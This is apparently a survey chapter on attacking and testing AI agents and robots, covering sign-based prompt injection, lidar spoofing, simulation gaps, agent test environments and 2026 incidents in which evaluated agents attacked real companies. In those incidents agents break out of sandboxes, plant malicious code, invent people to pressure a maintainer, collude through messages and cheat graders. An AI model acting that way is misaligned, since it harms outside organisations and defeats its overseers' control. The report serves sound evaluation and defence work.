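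An attacker can succeed without knowing what the user has asked the system to do. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, assuming that the attacker did know the name the system answered to. They put printed instructions on bags, books and posters near a camera-equipped ground vehicle. Across six models, overall success rates for the attacks on navigation ranged from 80% to 98%. GPT-4o followed the text in 93% of cases at one metre, 82% at three and 36% at five, where the letters were small in the image. On uneven grass, which blurred the pictures, the rate was 30%.

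An attack that fails when the vehicle is five metres from a sign may still succeed as the vehicle gets closer. Some models have longer-lasting protection because they read poorly. In simulation, Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the signs in only 16% to 35% of cases, and Ling and colleagues suggest that it reads text in images less well than the other models. Like the incompetence that protected some web agents, this protection may disappear as models improve. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) examines similar attacks on AI smart glasses, where the danger is that the wearer acts on the model's bad advice.

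### Patterns, projections and mirrors

An attacker can mislead a robot with an altered object that has no words on it. One way is to add an adversarial patch, a printed pattern optimised to disrupt a model. Most patches work only on the model used to design them, but *When Robots Obey the Patch*, by Lu, Yu and colleagues, presents a method for learning a single physical patch that also works on other vision-language-action models (VLAs).

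An attacker can project a pattern into a scene and then remove it. *Phantom Menace* includes a hardware test of this attack on a Franka Panda robot arm that had to pick up a block and put it down elsewhere. The arm had one camera over the table and another on its gripper. In ten runs each, the four VLAs tested completed the task 5, 8, 10 and 10 times without the projection, and 0, 1, 1 and 0 times with it.

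The attacker in this test only aimed to make the task fail, which is easier than making the arm perform a chosen movement. But random failures can still be dangerous. Across all the attacks in the study, the arm dropped objects, hit its surroundings, picked up the wrong thing or moved erratically.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes how ordinary mirrors can mislead lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. A mirror can redirect the pulses so that a false obstacle appears or a real one is hidden. In controlled tests, the mirrors disrupted object detection in Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, and triggered hazardous driving behaviour.

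### A pedestrian hidden from lidar

An attacker can also send false signals directly into a sensor. Such attacks on lidar are about a decade old, but the earlier physical demonstrations covered at most 15 metres, and none involved a vehicle approaching the attacker at more than 5 km/h, so it was unclear whether the attacks threatened a car at normal speed.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe a roadside device they built to attack lidar. It finds a lidar by its infrared light, uses a motor to follow it, and fires laser pulses that drown out the real reflections. On a private road, a car carrying a lidar drove towards a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h while the device attacked from as far as 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the detection software missed the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was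 20 metres away, which is the braking distance at that speed without any reaction time.

Some newer lidars vary the spacing of their pulses to recognise their own reflections. A second version of the attack was designed to get past this feature. At 60 km/h, it hid the pedestrian every time beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres it succeeded 50% of the time, but the software missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance without any attack, so the test shows no effect there.

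In a separate test, Autoware drove a vehicle equipped with an older type of lidar. The vehicle stopped seven metres from an inflatable car when there was no attack, but under attack it drove into the car at no more than 5 km/h. A false wall made the same vehicle stop and remain stopped. Sato and colleagues did not test the attack on a self-driving vehicle at high speed because they lacked a suitable track, but they argue that the crash would very probably occur at high speed too. That is plausible for a vehicle that detects obstacles by lidar alone, but less certain for one that also uses cameras.

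### From the simulator to the robot

Simulators let researchers run thousands of trials without breaking anything, but they simplify the physics that decides whether a robot succeeds. Friction is one example. To lift a kettle of mass m between two fingers, a gripper has to press with a force N large enough that

2μN ≥ mg,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ measures the friction between finger and handle. A filled kettle of 1.5 kg needs about 12 newtons per finger if μ is 0.6. If the handle is wet and μ is 0.3, it needs about 25. A model that learned to use 15 newtons in a simulator with dry handles will drop a wet kettle.

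A robot's gripper may behave differently in reality than in simulation, because soft fingers bend and let a handle rotate. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical vision-language-action model that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulator had idealised how the gripper gives under pressure, and its timing was perfectly regular. On real hardware, some commands arrive late, so the arm travels further than planned before it corrects. A simulator may also fail to reproduce how a particular camera handles glare.

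*Phantom Menace* tested the same four VLAs in a simulator and on the Franka arm, which allows a rough check of how much this matters. In the table, the percentage is the share of simulated tasks completed, averaged over four task sets with the attack at its strongest setting. The fraction is the share of runs completed on the real arm.

| Attack | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
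| None | 77%, 5/10 | 97%, 8/10 | 94%, 10/10 | 86%, 10/10 |
| Laser aimed at the camera | 0%, 0/10 | 48%, 0/10 | 53%, 0/10 | 61%, 0/10 |
| Projected pattern | 39%, 0/10 | 93%, 1/10 | 91%, 1/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Radio interference that adds coloured stripes | 46%, 0/10 | 96%, 0/10 | 93%, 6/10 | 84%, 0/10 |
| Ultrasound that drowns out the user's voice | 0%, 0/10 | 62%, 7/10 | 18%, 0/10 | 38%, 3/10 |
| False voice command not to move | 47%, 3/10 | 2%, 0/10 | 78%, 9/10 | 86%, 9/10 |

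Lu, Chen and colleagues see "strong alignment" between the two settings, and they are right about the voice attacks. The simulator even predicted that OpenVLA-OFT, the model that follows instructions most closely, would be the one to obey the false command.

Simulation greatly understated the effect of the study's six camera attacks. Under the strongest settings, the three better models still completed 74% of their simulated tasks on average. On the real arm, they completed 12 of 180 runs, or 7%. π0 completed 11 of those 12, although it and π0-FAST had performed about equally in simulation.

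Part of the difference may come from how the researchers simulated the attacks. For the laser, they blended a recorded pattern L into the camera image I:

I′ = (1 − α)I + αL.

Even at the strongest setting, α = 0.9, a tenth of the original image remains for the model to use, whereas a real camera sensor overwhelmed by a laser may record nothing of the scene. But the simulator alone can't explain the gap between the two tests, because the tasks and the trained policies also differed. The researchers started from the same models but trained them on simulated tasks for one test and on an hour of demonstrations with the real arm for the other.

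Ling and colleagues' sign attacks show a similar pattern in a simpler case. These are GPT-4o's rates of following a sign seen from different angles:

| Setting | Head-on | 20° | 45° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city | 92% | 92% | 74% | 61% |
| Simulated indoor spaces | 98% | 98% | 88% | 76% |
| Real vehicle | 93% | 90% | 69% | 12% |

The city simulator's results were within five points of the real vehicle's at viewing angles up to 45°, but off by 49 points beyond that. The paper calls the attack highly robust to viewing angle on hardware, which doesn't fit the result beyond 45°. The simulator overestimated the danger here, while simulation in *Phantom Menace* underestimated it, so researchers can't correct for the gap by always assuming that reality is worse.

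### Speed limits, second sensors and fences

The most dependable safeguards work independently of the model. A separate controller can cap an arm's speed and force, and cut the power if the force on the gripper exceeds a limit. If the controller doesn't take orders from the model, a sign or pattern that fools the model can't change that limit. Singh and colleagues include a relay that cuts the power in this way in their example of a warehouse robot on a test stand.

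A force limit on a robot arm takes effect only after the arm touches something. An arm moving at one metre per second with a 50-millisecond delay travels another five centimetres before it starts to brake. The limit also permits any harmful movement that is slow and gentle enough, such as pouring boiling water beside the cup or letting go of the kettle in mid-air. Similarly, a speed limit makes a car's crash less severe but doesn't correct its lidar's failure to detect a pedestrian.

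Additional sensors can help a robot detect false lidar readings. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on the way a robot uses lidar to work out its position, and a defence that relies on the robot's motion sensors. Lasers don't affect those sensors, so the robot can detect when its lidar reports movement that never happened. The paper reports that the defence detected the attacks and reduced the resulting errors in position.

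A second sensor protects the vehicle only if the software gives it enough weight. *SoK* (2025), which traces sensor attacks through a self-driving system, finds that several lidar attacks lead to a collision only when lidar dominates the combined sensor data. Deciding which sensor to rely on is difficult because braking whenever either one reports an obstacle makes it harder for an attacker to hide a real obstacle but easier to stop the car with a fake one. Adding cameras doesn't help against an attacker's written sign, because they all capture the same words.

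Ling and colleagues found that masking all text in the image was the most effective of the defences they tried, but it also hid signs that robots need. Masking only suspicious keywords left the robot vulnerable, since the attacks used ordinary words. A household robot could accept instructions only from people it recognises, but Burbano and colleagues point out that this doesn't work on a public street, where a car may have to obey a road worker it has never seen.

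Developers can also train a model on attacked images. In *Phantom Menace*, this raised OpenVLA's success rate on one set of tasks with blurred images from 0% to 67%, but lowered models' success without an attack by about 3% on average. The researchers tested the trained models on the same six kinds of camera attack used in training, and reported results only from the simulator, which had not reliably predicted the effects of those attacks. Making a model tolerate one disturbance may also create a new weakness. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, warn that VLAs robust to changes in lighting can be blind to colour.

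Factories have long used fences to keep people out of a robot's reach, whatever the robot does. A fence doesn't protect the objects inside it, and a home robot can't work behind one. Testing a robot inside a fence also provides little evidence of what happens when a person bumps into its arm. Singh and colleagues list human contact and untested combinations of delays among the risks that remain after their warehouse test.

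Developers therefore usually introduce a robot in stages, from a simulator to a fenced area and then to supervised work around people. Each stage can reveal problems that the previous one missed, but only if it includes enough trials. When it was not under attack, π0 completed all ten of its runs. A robot that fails 26% of the time would still have a 5% chance of doing the same (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. Even thousands of ordinary trials may not include the sign, mirror or laser that an attacker would choose.

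### Laboratories and robots in service

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, laboratories and closed roads. The hardware tests used a research robot arm, two small vehicles, a lidar on a car and a development platform running Autoware. Ling and colleagues acknowledge that their physical tests took place in fairly controlled surroundings. Sato and colleagues didn't attack any commercial robotaxis, and they note that services such as Waymo may have their own countermeasures. They reported their findings to companies that make self-driving vehicles.

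The closest thing to field evidence is a remark by Burbano and colleagues that online videos show autonomous vehicles having trouble interpreting road workers' signs. These are ordinary failures, not attacks, and the videos can't show how often they happen. To estimate the rate, researchers would need operators' records of collisions, emergency stops and human interventions, along with the distance driven or hours worked.

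## Building test environments, and tests that reached real systems

Operators have records only once their agents are in service. Before that, developers need somewhere to test them, and every option has a drawback. An agent that practises buying kettles in a real shop spends real money, and the price and stock may have changed by the next run. In a closed copy of the shop, its mistakes don't cost anyone money and every run can start from the same page, but the copy contains only what its builders thought to include. In 2026, several organisations also found that their test environments were less closed than they had believed.

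### Emulated tools, copied sites, synthetic webs and live sites

The simplest test environment contains no websites. In 2023, ToolEmu used a language model to emulate the agent's tools. When the agent asked to transfer money, the emulator generated the bank's reply. Researchers could test an agent with a dangerous tool without building the tool, but an emulator can contradict a balance it gave earlier or accept a transfer that a real bank would refuse.

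WebArena's copied websites, including an online shop and a forum like Reddit, date from the same period. A real program and database run behind the shop's pages, so items stay in the basket. Both designs are now outdated, but researchers still try new attacks and defences on WebArena's sites, as Villa and colleagues did with Prismata.

A synthetic web replaces a handful of copies with a large number of invented sites. The remaining option is to test on live sites.

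| Environment | Realism | Repeatability | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated tools | Low, because a model invents every reply | Fair, though replies can vary between runs | Strong, because no real service is involved |
| Copied sites | Working software, but few sites | Strong if each run starts from a fresh copy | Strong if the copy has no connection to the internet |
| Synthetic web | Many sites, with invented content | Strong if each run starts from a fresh copy | Strong if every request stays inside the test |
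| Live sites | Complete | Weak, because pages change and sites block agents | Weak, because actions affect real people |

Robot simulators involve a similar trade-off. For software, containment depends on the network around the test. An agent tested on a copy of a shopping site can still reach real systems if its machine has an open internet connection.

### Adding an attacker to an existing test

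WebArena was designed to measure whether agents complete tasks, and its sites contain no attackers. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that adds attackers without rebuilding the sites. It wraps the environment in a software layer called a gateway. After each of the agent's actions, the gateway inserts the attacker's content A before the agent receives its next observation. In the notation of the agent's loop, the agent receives O(sₜ + A) instead of O(sₜ).

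A short configuration file sets which part of the environment the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. In the kettle example, a researcher might let the attacker write one review, choose an attack that asks for the user's address, and count a success if the address reaches the attacker. The attacker controls nothing else in the shop, so the file puts a threat model into practice. The attacks are separate from the sites, so a researcher can reuse an attack on the copied forum or on a simulated airline's customer service desk.

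DoomArena's published results are for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but they show what can go wrong when researchers compare tests. Boisvert and colleagues illustrate the framework by replacing a malicious user with a malicious product catalogue, and report that the attack success rate against Claude rose from 2.7% to 39.1%. They attribute this to a small change in the configuration. But their full results show that the first figure comes from 50 airline tasks and the second from 115 retail tasks, with a differently designed agent and an attacker with a different goal. The increase therefore can't be attributed to the change of attacker alone.

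A test that scores a defence only by how many attacks it stops can also mislead. On the copied forum, instructions hidden in advertising banners succeeded against GPT-4o in 81% of tasks. Boisvert and colleagues then added a second model that watched for attacks and stopped the task when it detected one. No attacks succeeded with this defence, but the agent completed none of its tasks, compared with 11% under attack without it. An attacker who only wanted to stop the agent from working would therefore have succeeded.

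A closed environment is most useful when researchers want to change one thing and keep everything else the same. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, gave the same web tasks, tools and hostile pages to single agents and to teams of agents built on the same models. On live sites, the pages might have changed between the single-agent and team tests. In one attack, a page caused the members of a team to keep handing the task to one another until the work stalled. The attack had no effect on single agents, but for three of the four models it succeeded against teams an average of 80% of the time. The fourth model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected it 92% of the time.

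### Chrome's "mirror dimension"

Google tests Chrome's browsing agent, auto browse, in a synthetic web it calls a mirror dimension. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes thousands of simulated websites based on everyday tasks. One of the main aims of the synthetic web is to keep a model from recognizing that it is probably being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Google is concerned that a model that suspects a test may do things it otherwise wouldn't. An address such as "fake-sandbox-sites" would reveal the test, so the agent uses the same addresses as an ordinary user.

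1. The agent receives an ordinary request, such as downloading the latest episode of a podcast from YouTube. The request doesn't include a web address, so the agent has to work out where to go.
2. It opens YouTube's real address in a copy of Chrome that runs inside a gVisor sandbox.
3. The sandbox captures the connection before it can reach the internet and sends it to a local proxy.
4. The proxy answers with a synthetic page. Chrome would normally reject this page, because a site has to prove its identity with a certificate signed by an authority that the browser trusts. The proxy therefore creates a certificate for YouTube on the spot, signed by an authority that Google's engineers have added to this copy of Chrome.
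5. The agent clicks and types as usual. The synthetic site responds and keeps track of what has changed.
6. At any step, the engineers can insert an attack into the page's text, its images, its labels for screen readers or the tools it offers to agents.

What the agent does in one run must not affect the next. The certificate trick is safe here because it works only on a browser whose settings the tester controls.

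Agents also build most of the synthetic web. A person describes the task a site has to support. A research agent turns this into a specification, which for a shop might include a basket, coupon codes and a multi-page checkout. A builder agent writes the site's code, and critic agents then open the site in a browser, click through it and report faults. The builder's repairs sometimes cause new faults, so the critics check the site again after each round of repairs.

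This produces many websites efficiently, but they may be closer to a model's stereotype of a website than to real ones. A critic is more likely to notice a broken checkout button than the absence of the half-translated product descriptions, duplicate listings and disputes between reviewers that an agent would meet on a real marketplace. If related models build the sites and take the tests, they may also share blind spots.

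The mirror dimension is known only from Google's own account. Google describes the network and the site-building process but reports no measurements of either. It doesn't say how often agents suspected a test before or after the engineers made these changes, how often the inserted attacks succeeded, or whether an agent's score on the synthetic sites predicts how it behaves on the real ones. The design is a plausible way to make tests realistic, but outsiders can't yet tell how well it works.

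### Agents under test in real systems

Containment matters most in cybersecurity tests, where the agent's task is to break into something. In a typical exercise, called capture the flag, the agent has to find a secret piece of text on a practice network. To learn what a model could do for an attacker, developers switch off some of the safeguards that ordinary customers get. Between April and July 2026, agents in several of these tests attacked real organisations. These agents had been told to attack, so they are a poor guide to how often a shopping agent would misbehave. But their containment failed in ways that could affect other kinds of test.

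The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Press reports are the main source for models from Google and Meta, which were tested by Irregular, an Israeli company that also tested models for Anthropic and OpenAI.

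| Test | Boundary the testers assumed | Boundary that existed | Harm | Change made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | No internet, except for software packages from an internal service | Unknown flaws in that service gave agents a way out | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's research systems, with limited private data taken | More isolated sandboxes, and compulsory monitoring of models' reasoning |
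| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models | A simulation without internet access | Open internet | Unauthorised access to three organisations, including stolen credentials and data | More monitoring, and closer checks on outside testers |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | A simulation without internet access | Open internet | A real website exploited | Irregular paused the tests and added safeguards |
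| Irregular's tests of Google and Meta models | A closed test | Open internet | Three companies accessed by Gemini, and an outside organisation compromised by a Meta model | Google and Irregular changed the test process, and Irregular strengthened its environments |
| AISI's tests | Attacks only inside a simulated network, with the internet for downloading tools | Open internet, by choice | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code, with no resulting harm found | Internet access only when justified, and monitoring during each run |

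### A connection that nobody had noticed

The cases at Irregular began with a configuration mistake. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, the company said it had "unintentionally" made internet access available. Irregular attributed the Meta incident to the same fault as Anthropic's, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular said no model had escaped from a sandbox.

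Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look for the flag. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, when Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional company, it found and attacked the real one. The model obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of the company's live data.

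OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that the same coincidence of names had led a model in one of Irregular's tests to exploit a real website. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that such a coincidence also set off Google's incidents in May. Testers could avoid this by using internet addresses officially reserved for testing, but an agent would recognise those as fake, which Google was trying to prevent with its mirror dimension.

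In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model broke into a company's application, then concluded that the machine had nothing to do with the exercise and stopped.

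Nobody noticed these incidents at the time. Anthropic's earliest dates from April, but the company found all three of its incidents only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs were involved, about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions either. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* (2026), Google learned of its incidents from Irregular in late July, about two months after they happened.

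Sabin (2026) reported Google's case in September, in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. According to Engadget, Google told The Wall Street Journal that it hadn't considered public disclosure necessary because the companies had suffered no harm. Those companies remain unnamed, so outsiders can't check this. Google also didn't count the incidents as misalignment, meaning a model's failure to act as its developers intend, because the model had stopped each time it realised, after breaking in, that the service was real.

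Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. The false instructions are good evidence for this view, because a model told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat whatever it finds as simulated. But in all four Opus runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic says the models that continued did so because they assumed the real systems were part of the exercise, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. It also says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed.

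### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI gave its agents internet access, so they didn't get online by finding a hole in the network. It wanted them to download their own tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker. AISI meant to limit what they did online. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed which practice networks were in scope and named some systems that were not, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet.

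AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, spread across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. Other attempts targeted real people and other AI systems. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but some actions had limited effects, and GitHub had to help remove what the agents left behind. AISI acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

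AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. But it detected the data only as it was leaving. Monitoring designed for the test might have detected the earlier actions.

The institute already used detailed network controls in its other tests and is now adding them to its practice networks. As with the kettle-tracker agent, approving all of GitHub would not be enough, because it is an obvious place to download tools and also where the agent tried to plant its code. A rule that allowed downloads but blocked posting would have stopped the agent from planting code there, though it might make some exercises less realistic.

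### Agents that broke through

In OpenAI's case, unlike the other two, the agents had no direct internet access and gained it by exploiting previously unknown flaws. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. The only opening was an internal service that supplied software packages. An internal research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents used the package service to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another.

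The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they thought it might hold solutions to their exercises. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. OpenAI has also found that the agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet, but people who could have acted on this didn't understand its importance. In early July, the agents' activity brought the package service down. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents were communicating and reaching the internet again. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

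METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published an analysis of these events at OpenAI's request, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of the missed warnings in May therefore comes from OpenAI alone.

Some of the agents knew they were going beyond their instructions. According to OpenAI, one reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part. Claude, by contrast, was mistaken about where it was through most of its runs.

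Hard tasks seem to have made matters worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because AISI's agents also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions. AISI now checks that each task has a permitted solution, and OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop.

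A test can also fail to detect a problem. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating, and OpenAI's grader didn't check how they got it. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that tests should score an agent's steps as well as its result, for example by counting the constraints it breaks. OpenAI is now expanding the use of graders that do this.

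OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring knowing about the incident. No such monitor was running on these tests, which was the more basic problem. OpenAI also found that its ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100, though it gives no underlying rates. A test without those protections measures what a model can do, but poorly predicts what the finished product would do.

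OpenAI's and AISI's tests also stopped being repeatable, because agents in one run could affect what agents in another encountered. At OpenAI, agents read messages from agents working on other tasks. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's model had exposed. AISI's 10 runs are therefore not independent, and the difference between Mythos 5 and Sol partly reflects what was already available for agents to find when each run began.

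### What the agents believed

The incidents also provide some evidence about evaluation awareness. Let h_T be the chance that an agent does something harmful when it believes it is in a test, and h_R the chance when it believes the situation is real. Suppose it believes it is in a test in a share q of test runs and a share q′ of ordinary use. If nothing else differs, the harm rate measured in the test exceeds the rate in ordinary use by

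(q − q′)(h_T − h_R).

Google's work on realistic addresses and certificates is an attempt to make tests harder for agents to recognise. Whether a test understates or overstates harm depends on how the agent's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. For example, suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes ordinary use for a test. If it causes harm 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time otherwise, its harm rate will be 3.6% in tests and 10% in ordinary use. If the two rates are reversed, its harm rate will be 8.4% in tests and 2% in ordinary use.

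In several of the 2026 cases, agents seem to have acted harmfully because they believed they were in a test. People often worry about the opposite problem, that an agent will behave well only because it suspects someone is watching. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing its package would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation and published it. Anthropic's research model and Google's Gemini stopped once they concluded that their targets were real, but Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into differences between three models in three different exercises.

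Awareness of a test can also cause harm. Some of OpenAI's agents read about their exercise online and decided that a correct flag would not be enough to earn a good score. In many cases, this led them to keep attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the flag. They were wrong about how OpenAI's grader worked, so the additional attacks did not improve their scores.

None of these accounts measures h_T or h_R. An agent's written reasoning gives some idea of what it believed, but that belief can change several times during a run. AISI says its evidence is mixed on when its agents understood they were acting in the real world.

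Realistic details don't guarantee that an agent will believe its environment is real. Mythos 5 concluded that it was in a simulation partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the certificates it encountered, although the certificates were genuine. It also took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged. The browser accepts Google's certificates, but an agent able to inspect them might correctly conclude that it is in a simulation.

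Testers therefore can't rely on an agent's beliefs to keep a test safe. Anthropic thinks Claude would probably not have gone onto the internet if its instructions had clearly stated which systems were in scope. Clear instructions are easy to write and worth having, but they also remind the agent that it is in a test. Google can safely let its agent believe it is visiting the real YouTube, because the sandbox sends every request to the local proxy whatever the agent thinks. Irregular's environments had no such barrier, so only a false statement in Claude's instructions separated it from real companies.

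## What a test result says about deployment

Even a test that stays inside its sandbox produces a number that people can easily misread. Suppose a developer reports that 2% of prompt injections succeeded against its shopping agent. A customer who wants to know what that means for real purchases has to ask about five things:

- The attacker's goal. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested granted unnecessary permissions more readily than they gave up bank details.
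- The number of attempts. A low rate per attempt may be little protection against an attacker who can try a hundred times.
- The harness. The same model can follow a hostile page in one harness and ignore it in another.
- The safeguards that the testers switched off. OpenAI's models were far less likely to attack infrastructure with the ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions in place.
- Partial success. In the WASP tests, injections diverted agents far more often than they achieved the attacker's goal.

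### One model in six harnesses

*Harness Matters* measures how much the software around a model changes the result. Its 505 attack tasks cover malicious users, prompt injections on web pages and deceptive page design. The researchers ran them on six harness configurations, each with seven models.

They also gave every agent a harmless version of each task, such as clicking a genuine download button. If an agent avoided the attack but failed the harmless version too, they dropped the case, because it might have been incompetent rather than careful. The attack success rate is then

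successful attacks / (successful attacks + genuine defences).

Averaged over the models, it ranged from 20% for the harness Agent-E to 42% for SeeAct. The choice of model made a similar difference, from 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 42% for Qwen3-VL-30B. But the two choices also interact, as these attack success rates for two of the models show:

| Harness | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 16% | 25% |
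| Browser Use, with screenshots | 36% | 25% |
| Skyvern 1.0 | 38% | 8% |
| Browser Use, text only | 39% | 27% |
| SeeAct | 43% | 31% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 57% | 22% |

Claude resisted more attacks than GPT-4o in five of the six harnesses, but GPT-4o resisted more in Agent-E. A company that compared the models only in Agent-E would therefore choose the less resistant one for the other five.

These overall rates also combine very different attacks. Skyvern 1.0 followed 8% of the injections on web pages but carried out 33% of malicious users' requests. For Agent-E, the figures were 25% and 8%. Of the two harnesses, a shop worried about hostile reviews would prefer Skyvern, and a forum worried about abusive users would prefer Agent-E.

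Small design choices explain some of the differences. One part of Agent-E plans the task and another operates the browser, and injected text could pass between them as a trusted instruction. The researchers gave the planner the user's original request so that it could compare such text with what the user had asked for. In a sample of 100 web attacks, this raised the share stopped at the planning stage from 19% to 44% of those that had not already been stopped.

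Excluding the cases of incompetence also raises the attack success rate. Only 61% of tasks counted, because Agent-E wasn't capable enough in the rest. Attacks succeeded in 20% of the tasks that counted, or about 12% of all tasks. The 12% figure is a better guide to what an attacker would achieve against Agent-E as it is, while the 20% figure better indicates what might happen once a more capable version can finish the tasks it now fails.

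### The same task with and without a trap

Wu and colleagues found that an agent may take a harmful action even when the page contains nothing meant to persuade it. *Harness Matters* also included test pages with a risky element but no injected text. In the injection tests, SeeAct took the unsafe action in 50% of these cases and in 49% of those with injected text. A reader who saw only the second figure would blame the injections for unsafe actions that were about as common without them.

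*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of comparison into every test. Agents attempt capture-the-flag exercises on small websites, each with a vulnerability that leads to the flag. Each exercise has a clean version and versions with one added trap, such as a note pointing to a fake administrator's page or a message that makes a false flag look correct. The vulnerability, the route to the solution and the real flag stay the same, so the researchers can attribute a consistent change in the results to the trap.

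Six models captured 41% of the flags in the clean exercises. The researchers then concentrated on the exercises that the models could usually solve, because they couldn't measure a trap's effect on an agent that failed the clean version. The most consistent effect was extra work. Agents that still found the flag typically took about 20 more turns and 2,000 more reasoning tokens, the units of text providers use to measure a model's work. A test that records only success or failure would miss this extra work.

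The effect on success varied much more. Gemma-4 31B lost almost no flags, while GPT-OSS 120B typically lost half or more of its flags to the two most damaging kinds of trap. The ranking also depends on what counts as falling for a trap:

| Model | Runs in which it followed the decoy | Solved after following it | Solved without following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |
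| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |

DeepSeek appears the most vulnerable if following the decoy counts as a successful attack, but GPT-OSS does much worse if only a lost flag counts. GPT-OSS also spent a median of about 14 steps on the decoys, versus about 4 for the other two models. The last two columns don't compare the models on identical tasks, so some of the gap between GPT-OSS and the others may arise because it followed decoys more often in exercises it found difficult.

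Golinelli and colleagues conclude that models that do better in the clean exercises also resist traps better. Their results support this only weakly. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS captured almost the same number of flags in the clean exercises, 24 and 23 out of 55, but the traps affected them very differently. Each combination of model, exercise and trap also had only five trials, and five successes out of five are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

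The researchers acknowledge that they didn't add harmless text of similar length as a comparison, which would have shown how much of the extra work came from having more to read. Their traps were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could replace one that failed.

### Attackers who change their approach

Many tests reuse a published set of attacks that worked on earlier models. If a defence stops all of them, the result shows only that it stops those attacks, and its developers may have designed it around them. In deployment, an attacker who sees an attempt fail can reword it, move it elsewhere on the page or target a weakness in the defence itself.

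In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get a model to break its rules. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

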